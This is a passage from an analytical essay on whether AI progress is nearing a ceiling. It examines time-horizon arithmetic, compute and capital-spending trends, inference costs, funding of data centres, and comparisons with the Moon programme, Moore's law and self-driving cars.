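Whether the remaining gains matter depends on how error affects ability, and the two are far from proportional. Lohn gives the example of multiplication, where a model writes its answer one digit at a time and a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. Suppose the answer has ten digits. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right only 11% of the time. At 95% per digit it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A modest improvement per digit can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. But improving from 99% to 99.9% per digit removes nine-tenths of the remaining digit errors and raises the success rate by only nine percentage points.

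The gains run out here because the task has a fixed length. If tasks can get longer, they don't. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work this out for a model that gets each step right with probability p, never corrects a mistake, and fails the task if it makes one. Its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

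H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Together, the last two improvements would let the model complete tasks a hundred times as long. On a benchmark of single-step questions, they would appear as gains of 0.9 and 0.09 points, and people would reasonably conclude that progress on the benchmark was over.

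Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models carry out long tasks in practice. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then gave it words one at a time and asked for a running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best openly available model in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Using a larger model did not fix this problem, but letting the model reason before answering did. When models had to do all the steps in one go, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, failed at four.

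The formula explains why diminishing returns per step are compatible with exponential growth in the time horizon, but not how fast the horizon has grown. For small error rates, H is inversely proportional to the error, so doubling the horizon means halving the error, which takes 90 times the compute under the Chinchilla law. With compute growing fourfold a year, the horizon would double about every three years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months, possibly falling to four months in 2024. Larger training runs of the same kind can't account for most of that growth. The rest must have come from better methods or from running the models for longer, and which of these it was matters greatly to the sceptics' case.

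Large cuts in error can also make no difference. Fogelson and colleagues point out that chess programs could go on improving for a very long time, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength is worthless to someone who only wants to beat people. They also compare two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch, so the gains shrink to nothing as the success rate nears 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish with an acceptable chance of success, and continues to benefit from better models. Whether the remaining gains matter can therefore depend on how someone uses the model. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) observes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. That is likely wherever a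 single failure has serious consequences.

### The test in 2023 and 2024

Sceptics have applied the test to AI before, so we can compare their inferences with what happened. In December 2023, Lohn converted OpenAI's published curve for GPT-4's programming ability into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train.

| Cost of training | Share of programs that work |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
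| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |

Spending 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 cost would gain about 17 points, which is a strong case for diminishing returns. But Lohn noticed that the record on this test was already 94.4%, reached by adapting GPT-4 at a tiny fraction of the cost. The curve showed the cost of one way to improve and left out a much cheaper one.

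Lohn took the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's main releases, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, as one sign that the drive for larger models was weakening. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have arrived in 2028, but it came out about 880 days after GPT-4. Release timing is equally weak evidence for and against a slowdown, because a company can attach a number to any model it likes.

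The better-known trial began in November 2024, after OpenAI had finished the first round of training on a large new model known internally as Orion. According to a Bloomberg report quoted on Econlib, Orion missed the company's performance targets, did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on, and was one of several disappointments at three leading companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely collected the other reports in his Obsolete Newsletter. Employees told The Information that Orion was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, had plateaued. Lovely noted that Sutskever had an interest in the claim, because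 he had by then started a company with much less money than its rivals.

The reports showed only that one very expensive model, Orion, had improved less than OpenAI hoped. Nobody outside the company knew how much compute had gone into Orion or what error the scaling law had predicted for it, so the reports did not establish that the model had fallen short of the law. Gwern made this complaint at the time. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

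People inferred much more. Lovely considered a possible collapse in AI investment and longer waits for advanced AI, but concluded more carefully that returns to pre-training seemed to be levelling off and that AI would probably keep improving, though more slowly than over the previous dozen years. Lovely added a caveat that proved decisive, which was that OpenAI had recently shown o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, and that this might be another way forward if people could afford it.

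Time horizons rose from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 to about 40 hours in November 2026, so progress sped up in the period for which the diminishing-returns test had suggested a slowdown.

The premise may well have been right, since the two-part curve that Ge and colleagues fitted puts the inflection point for base models in the same month as the reports, though that fit has its own problems. The mistake was to generalize from one input to AI as a whole. When an extra dollar buys less improvement in pre-training than elsewhere, developers spend it elsewhere, and AI as a whole keeps improving. The test would show a late position on the S-curve only if returns were poor on the best option available, including options that developers have only begun to try.

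### Ord's case that the replacement is running out

But there might not be another cheap option next time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued this in a series of essays. According to a summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he shows in one of them that reinforcement learning "scales much worse than inference or pre-training". Inference means running a model after training, and a reasoning model uses more of it when it thinks for longer.

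Ord's figures come mostly from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute for inference, when the model works out its answers, raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times the training compute, which is four tenfold increases instead of two. Each jump between the early GPT models used about 100 times more pre-training compute, and earlier estimates suggested that about 1,000 times more inference compute would have a similar effect. If reinforcement learning again needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, one such jump would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

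This was affordable at first only because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, or about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, making it 5.5 times as large. In October 2025 Ord judged that the leading companies were close to that point. There might be one more affordable tenfold increase, but after that most further progress from compute would have to come from running models for longer, which adds to the cost of each use.

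A year later, the forecast of slower progress looks wrong. The horizon doubled three times in twelve months, from about five hours to about forty. The calculation of training costs still holds, so another part of the argument must be wrong. The slopes came from a few charts by one company, nearly all for mathematics problems, and later training methods may have been more efficient. Pre-training may also have had more room for improvement. Or companies may have achieved the gains through longer runs, as Ord expected.

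### Are longer horizons just longer runs?

If they did, the time-horizon trend would be less impressive than it looks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a sceptical essay from 2026, suggests that the horizon might be growing exponentially mainly because people let the models run for exponentially longer. It cites a benchmark of pencil puzzles on which the best model cost $8.08 per attempt, the runner-up $5.07, and GPT-3.5, which solved nothing, $0.0015.

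Part of this is surely right, but it doesn't follow that the older models only lacked time. METR normally lets a model continue until its success rate stops rising, and the older models reach that point early. For example, a project that METR (2026) described in July gave several models budgets of around $10,000 to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but all of it disappeared when METR rechecked the results. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Models have therefore also become better at using a large budget.

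A more serious worry is that the newest models achieve their results at prices nobody would pay. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate an hourly rate for each model, which is the cost of a task divided by the time a person would need for it. At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But each model became much more expensive near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and it failed half of them.

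Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and said the time-horizon record, like Formula 1, shows what is possible rather than what is practical. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an unusually expensive model.

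*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, replies that rising AI costs lead to an economic ceiling only if they grow as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose an AI does a one-hour task for $4 where a person would charge $120, and a later AI does a ten-hour task for $40 where a person would charge $1,200. The cost has risen tenfold, but the AI is still a thirtieth of the price of the person, and this could continue indefinitely. If the later AI had needed $400, its share of the human price would have risen from 3% to 33%, and another such step would make it more expensive than the person. Redwood Research suspected that most of the progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but the curves in its post are illustrations, not data.

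METR's public data on individual runs support the reply, at least for models before GPT-6. At list prices, successful runs on tasks near a model's own 50% horizon typically cost about 3% of what a human would cost, and that share did not rise as horizons grew. Successful runs are probably cheaper than average, so the true share may be higher, but this bias would not obviously hide an upward trend.

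Ord's method for calculating the hourly rates is also flawed. He divided the spending limit for each task by the model's horizon. The limit has to be high enough for the most expensive tasks the model completes, and many of those are much longer than its horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but it typically spent about $1.29 when it succeeded at tasks of that length.

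### What a finished task cost in 2026

The newest models look expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long computing tasks from October, puts the cost of each solved task at $19 for Hunyuan hy4, a cheap model, and $838 for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest one tested. Most of the money went on tasks that the models never solved and on the last hour of work. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, $838 pays for about seven hours of an engineer's time, so using Astra saves money only if the task would take an engineer longer than that.

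The last small improvement can be especially expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average cost of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Opus 4.7 therefore cost more than five times as much for a score 0.018 higher. But spending more does not reliably produce a better result. In the first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), published in July, Grok 4.5 had the highest pass rate at about $11 per task, while several models with moderate to high costs solved very few tasks.

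How expensive a model looks also depends on what counts as a gain. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on cost per successful attempt but second on cost per task completed correctly all 20 times. A company that can easily spot and retry failed attempts should prefer a cheaper model, while one that can't may find a more expensive one better value.

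All these figures compare different models at about the same date. They show that the best results are expensive, as they probably always have been, but not whether they are getting more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked costs from April 2024 to November 2025 in *The Price of Progress*, and found that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. When they held cost fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was about half as fast, so higher spending accounted for about half the progress on that test. It explained much less of the progress in competition mathematics and software engineering, perhaps because reinforcement learning had improved the models there without making them more expensive to run.

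It is harder to find signs that each extra unit of running time has started to yield smaller gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that newer models score higher and can make use of longer runs, while the rate of improvement per token (a short piece of text) has no consistent trend. If AI were close to a ceiling that running time couldn't overcome, we would expect that rate to fall.

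In the NanoGPT contest, each gain seems to have taken about as much work as the last. METR asked two leading contributors how much work went into their improvements, and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind the others. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, with no clear increase since January 2025. METR found this surprising and considers the estimates very uncertain. Volunteers had by then cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than two. If the estimates are right, a field can improve enormously without showing diminishing returns, but the volunteers could still hit a limit next month without the effort per gain rising first.

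The high cost of using the best models also tends not to last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching any given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the tasks that cost $838 with GPT-6 Astra would cost $84 to $168 after one year and $8 to $34 after two. A high price would then delay the use of a new ability by a year or two, but it would not show that the next ability is out of reach.

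## The resource-growth signal: what rapidly rising inputs do and do not show

The price of any given ability falls quickly, but AI developers have not used the savings to spend less. They spend more every year, and many people take this as a warning:

1. AI has progressed steadily because its inputs have grown exponentially.
2. The inputs cannot keep growing at this rate for long.
3. So AI progress will slow when their growth slows.

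This argument is about how fast AI improves, not whether it will hit a ceiling. Its conclusion could be true on any of the three readings, since progress could slow to a gentler exponential and AI could still manage year-long tasks later. To support the late reading, the argument would also have to show that inputs will soon stop growing and that AI can't improve much without that growth.

### How fast the inputs are growing

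Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of estimates updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty interval of fourfold to sixfold. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to the fivefold estimate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

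Other inputs have grown more slowly. Except for the last two rows, the figures below come from the same page and two other Epoch AI publications, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *The finances of AI*. Employee numbers are only a rough stand-in for research staff.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train a leading language model | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× |
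| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| The world's stock of AI computing power, 2025 | about 3× |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2025 to 2026 | about 1.8× |
| Employees at Anthropic and at OpenAI | 3× and 1.7× |

OpenAI's computing power can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the total rises. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world's, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch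 AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

Longer training runs are a smaller source of growth, and they may reach their limit sooner. Developers have lengthened their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, and the leading models would reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

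The second premise is therefore plausible, but people have announced the slowdown too early before. CSET wrote in the 2023 brief that calculated the cost of improving GPT-4 that growth in compute for the largest models "appears to be slowing", but that compute kept growing about fivefold a year.

### Who is paying

Most of the money for chips and data centres comes from a few very large companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent a record $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. By October 2026, they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald's (2026) calculation from their latest guidance in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street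 wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets a total of $828 billion by adding SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and using the top of each company's range.

Some of this growth reflects higher prices rather than more compute. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to higher memory chip prices.

The companies used to pay for their data centres out of earnings. In an analysis that The Decoder reported, Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23%. Epoch calculated that spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

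Free cash flow, the operating cash a company has left after capital spending, turned negative on schedule at three of four large technology companies. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of the third-quarter results, puts it at about minus $33.5 billion for Amazon, minus $9.1 billion for Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion for Meta and plus $18.6 billion for Microsoft. Together the four spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Including Oracle would have made the total worse, since its free cash flow turned negative before the others' and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*).

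Any business that expands fast enough can have negative free cash flow while making a profit, because it pays for assets such as data centres at once and earns from them over many years. Alphabet's figure also includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and a stock of chips it was building up to sell. But the companies can't keep increasing their spending by 70% a year from their own earnings. They have to borrow, sell shares or persuade someone else to build the data centres.

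So far lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

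That seems right for the next year or two. But these loans are bets on future revenue, so they are evidence of confidence, not of returns. The guarantees also come from companies whose income depends on the AI boom, so a fall in demand would hurt Anthropic and its guarantors at the same time.

Spending forecasts vary widely. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 37%, and 王 reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts' forecasts levelling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Recent forecasts have been too low, and the four companies' own plans for 2026 rose by about 14% between January and October. Still, if spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the present US economy.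 The $3 trillion in signed commitments that Stanciuc reports, some of them 30-year leases, will help stop spending from collapsing but can't make it grow.

### What slower compute growth would do to the time horizon

We can work out roughly what a slowdown would cost. For illustration, let the time horizon be proportional to compute raised to the power 1.5, and let this exponent include the better algorithms that developers find when they have more compute for experiments. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the horizon grows by g^1.5, and its doubling time in months is

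12 × ln 2 / (1.5 × ln g)

With compute growing fourfold a year, the horizon grows eightfold, doubling every four months. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from the about 40 hours reported in November 2026 to 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Annual growth of compute | Annual growth of horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 11× | 3.4 months | 1.6 years |
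| 4× | 8× | 4 months | 1.9 years |
| 2.5× | 4× | 6 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.5× | 1.8× | 14 months | 6.4 years |
| None | None | Never doubles | Never |

The difference between the last two rows matters more than the differences among the first four. As long as compute grows at any steady rate, the horizon grows exponentially and has no ceiling. It flattens only if compute does, and the ceiling then depends on how much compute developers add before they stop. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about 14 times today's compute, because 14^1.5 is a little over 50. If compute grew only tenfold before stopping, the horizon would level off at about 1,300 hours, while a hundredfold increase would take it to 40,000.

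Compute can keep growing for years after spending stops growing. If companies spend the same amount every year and chips improve by 49% a year, the computing power they add each year also grows by 49%. The total stock grows faster than that at first, because each year's purchases are large compared with what the companies already own. If companies had been adding 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the total would be about 5 times as large three years after spending levelled off and 13 times as large after five, ignoring chips that wear out. So even if spending stays flat from 2027, as analysts expect, the world's compute would grow enough for year-long tasks a little over five years later. Epoch AI makes the same point without the arithmetic and sees no reason to expect a "wall" when compute growth slows.

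All of this depends on the exponent staying at 1.5, and on how much of the progress really comes from compute.

### The Whitfill model and its assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues, whose rule that the horizon grows in proportion to compute appeared earlier, derive it in three steps. They first assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises the horizon by γ%, then

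growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

They next borrow a standard economic model of how researchers find ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute available for experiments, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Finally, they assume that developers always split their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both kinds of compute then grow at the same rate, and the growth rate of the horizon is γ(1 + λ/β) times that rate. The multiplier γ(1 + λ/β) is the constant c.

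In the model, algorithms keep improving even if compute stops growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. This is because the second equation makes A grow as t^(1/β) when E is fixed.

The rule holds only if γ stays the same as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues test this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, model families whose members differ in size but use nearly the same training methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for how efficiently developers had trained each model raised this to 95%. The points level off somewhat at the top, which could be an early sign that γ is falling. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

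They then applied OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are greater for longer horizons and higher reliability because more of the required progress would have to happen after the slowdown begins.

Progress since then has been faster than either of those dates implies. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings above 40, so AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027 at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. The slowdown isn't due until 2028, so the model's main prediction is still untested, but its constant, c, was already too low. In the data up to 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, which makes c about 1. If the horizon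 grows tenfold a year while compute grows fourfold or fivefold, c is between 1.4 and 1.7. Either a given increase in compute now lengthens the horizon more than it did before, or something other than compute is contributing.

The most important assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. If that improvement continued regardless of compute, then in the fourfold case, where the doubling time is four months, a fall in compute growth to 1.5-fold would lengthen the doubling time to about 6.4 months, rather than the 14 months expected if algorithmic progress slowed too. With no growth in compute, it would be 8.4 months, only slightly slower than the trend from 2019 to 2025.

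The truth is probably somewhere in between. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and some ideas work only at large scale, so a shortage of compute would surely slow them. But progress also depends on researchers' ideas, and the paper's appendix shows that the simple rule holds only if research labour slows along with compute.

### The Moon programme and Moore's law

Rapid growth in inputs has sometimes ended badly, but growth in inputs has also supported progress for decades. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, uses the American space programme to illustrate how AI might plateau. NASA began in 1958 with 0.1% of the federal budget. Its share rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, making it 40 times larger by 1965. Someone extrapolating from the 1960s might have expected a Moon base and people on Mars. Within another five years the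 share had halved, and it never recovered. Twelve men walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had returned when Carlini was writing.

Carlini argued that NASA achieved its feats by brute force, with technology that couldn't sustain the pace, and that taxpayers eventually asked what they were getting because landing people on the Moon earned no money. Carlini saw the same brute force in language models, where the cost of the most expensive training runs rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions in five years. But this was one of two stories meant to justify wide uncertainty. In the other, AI resembles computer chips, because each generation helps engineers build the next.

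The first Moon landing came about four years after NASA's share of the federal budget peaked. Results can keep improving after funding has begun to fall, so impressive new models would not show that investment in AI was secure.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues (2020) showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that it held for decades only because research effort multiplied. They estimated that each doubling came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An observer in 1985 who saw effort rising steeply for the same rate of progress could have concluded that the trend would soon end, but it continued for decades.

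Rising inputs came before a halt in one case and accompanied long growth in the other. Two cases are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but they show that rising inputs are compatible with both outcomes.

The growth rates were also very different. A 40-fold rise in seven years is about 69% a year, while an 18-fold rise over some four decades is about 7%. Capital spending on AI has been growing at about 70% a year, almost exactly as fast as NASA's share did, so on this comparison AI looks much more like the Moon programme. An industry can increase its research effort by 7% a year for a very long time, but not by 70%.

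AI's funding looks more like the chip industry's than NASA's. Chipmakers could use the proceeds from each generation of chips to develop the next, whereas NASA depended on the government continuing to fund it. If AI earns enough to support its present level of spending, investment could stop growing without falling by half, and compute would continue to rise as chips improved. If it doesn't, the no-growth row of the table is a real possibility.

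### Does the money follow returns or replace them?

Spending can grow in response to success or to hide a lack of it. Revenue per unit of compute, the price of a fixed level of ability, and the gains developers make with the same amount of compute can help distinguish the two.

OpenAI's revenue roughly kept pace with its compute during 2025. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion a year later. Subtracting Anthropic's share leaves about $5.5 billion and $21 billion for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew over the same year from the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million. Annual revenue per H100-equivalent therefore fell only from about $13,800 to $12,400. Computing power had been getting about 30% cheaper each year, so revenue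 per dollar of compute probably rose.

Anthropic's finances have improved much more. Using projections available in December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the company would spend $9.7 billion that year and bring in $4.5 billion in revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year, while its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. The 2026 spending figure leaves out staff and other costs, but revenue has clearly grown faster than compute spending.

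OpenAI's position in 2026 is weaker. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute during the year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. Its revenue isn't quite comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers and OpenAI counts only its own share.

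Spending by the companies that own the data centres is growing faster than their sales. Fitzgerald reports that capital spending on Amazon's cloud business doubled in a year, while 王 reports that its revenue grew by 39%. Revenue grew by 48% at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and by 103% at Google's, partly because Google had begun to sell its chips to others. We expect sales to lag in any building boom, and Microsoft's signed contracts for future sales had risen 73% to $677 billion. If sales growth still lags after the new data centres have run for a year or two, that will be much stronger evidence of overspending.

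Rental prices for AI chips indicate whether customers want the capacity that already exists. They had fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. That rise is hard to reconcile with a glut. It doesn't prove that the chips were earning enough to cover their cost, though, because AI companies with plenty of investors' money can also bid up prices.

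Even strong revenue says more about whether spending can continue than about whether models will improve, since adoption can keep growing after progress stops.

The price of a fixed level of AI ability reflects technical progress more directly than resource growth does. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this price falls five- to tenfold a year, which suggests that developers are not relying on more computing power alone, though the data end in 2025. More recent evidence also suggests this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support more agents. Meta, whose Muse models are expensive to run, told investors that it expected to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. This is only the company's forecast, but outsiders can check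 it in 2027.

Gains at constant compute would be the best evidence, because a larger training budget cannot produce them. One estimate is that better algorithms provide a 3.5-fold improvement each year, and the NanoGPT contest is a small example of such gains. The faster progress since reasoning models appeared is indirect evidence. Training compute had already been growing about fivefold a year for several years, so faster compute growth does not seem to explain the acceleration.

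But reasoning models also use more compute when they run, and the training figures are weakest for the period that matters, because Epoch AI says it has limited data on the compute used to train private companies' leading models after early 2025. Todd noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to be ahead of trend on programming tasks, cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. One explanation is that Anthropic trained an unusually large model, which brought forward progress that the company couldn't repeat at the same pace. Without knowing how much compute went into the model, outsiders can't tell how much of its improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

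## The precedent of self-driving cars

Costs and spending don't reveal where the ceiling is, so people also look at how similar technologies turned out. Self-driving cars are an obvious comparison, because they also rely on machine learning and their makers also expected quick success. Written out, the argument is:

1. In the 2010s, companies demonstrated impressive driverless cars and promised them to the public within a few years.
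2. The promises failed for about a decade.
3. AI companies now demonstrate impressive models and make similar promises.
4. So forecasts for AI deserve the same discount.

A technology can fall behind schedule because it has reached a limit or because it needs to improve more than people expected. Only a limit would support the view that AI is late on its S-curve. If driverless cars were merely slow to develop, they give us a reason to expect delays in AI but not a plateau.

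### Predictions and outcomes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked these promises for years. His *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) quotes several from Elon Musk of Tesla and Chris Urmson, who once led the Google project that became Waymo. Brooks had published dated predictions of his own on 1 January 2018, and he scores them every January, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026).

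| Year | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google co-founder | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2015 | Urmson | His son won't need a driving licence in 2020 | By 2019 he expected driverless cars to spread over 30 to 50 years |
| 2015 | Musk | Teslas will have complete autonomy by 2017 | Tesla's paying passengers still rode with a safety monitor at the end of 2025 |
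| 2018 | Waymo, under John Krafcik | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| 2018 | Brooks | No driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city before 2032 | Waymo had something very like this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| 2018 | Brooks | No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in November 2026 |
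| 2019 | Musk | A million Teslas that need no attention from a driver in 2020 | None |
| 2019 | Brooks | No driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 | Correct |
| 2025 | Musk | 500 Tesla taxis in Austin by the end of the year | Musk cut the target to about 60 in November |

The size of the discount depends on whose forecast we use. What Brin said would take five years took eight, so we would multiply forecasts by 1.6. Musk's 2015 forecast of two years had not come true after ten, which would make the multiplier at least five.

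How accurate the forecasts were also depends on what counts as driverless. Brooks lists 20 predictions by car and technology executives, 18 of them due by 2025, and counts none as fulfilled. He excludes Waymo's cars, which have nobody at the wheel, because they can request advice from remote staff when they run into difficulty. If Waymo's service does count, it arrived several years later than the executives predicted and eight years before the 2032 date Brooks forecast. By his stricter definition, his forecast could still prove right.

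A commenter in calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard* thread on Hacker News accused Brooks of "rules lawyering", since humans step in so rarely. Brooks wrote that companies don't advertise how often this happens, but that people believe it is every few miles. Figures from California's regulator suggest it happens much less often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops where remote staff helped a car between July and September 2026. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. The count may leave out requests for help sent while a car is moving, so Brooks could be right about those.

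### The record up to late 2026

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the early leader. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service later that year and closed it in December 2024. Uber, Lyft and Apple also gave up their self-driving projects.

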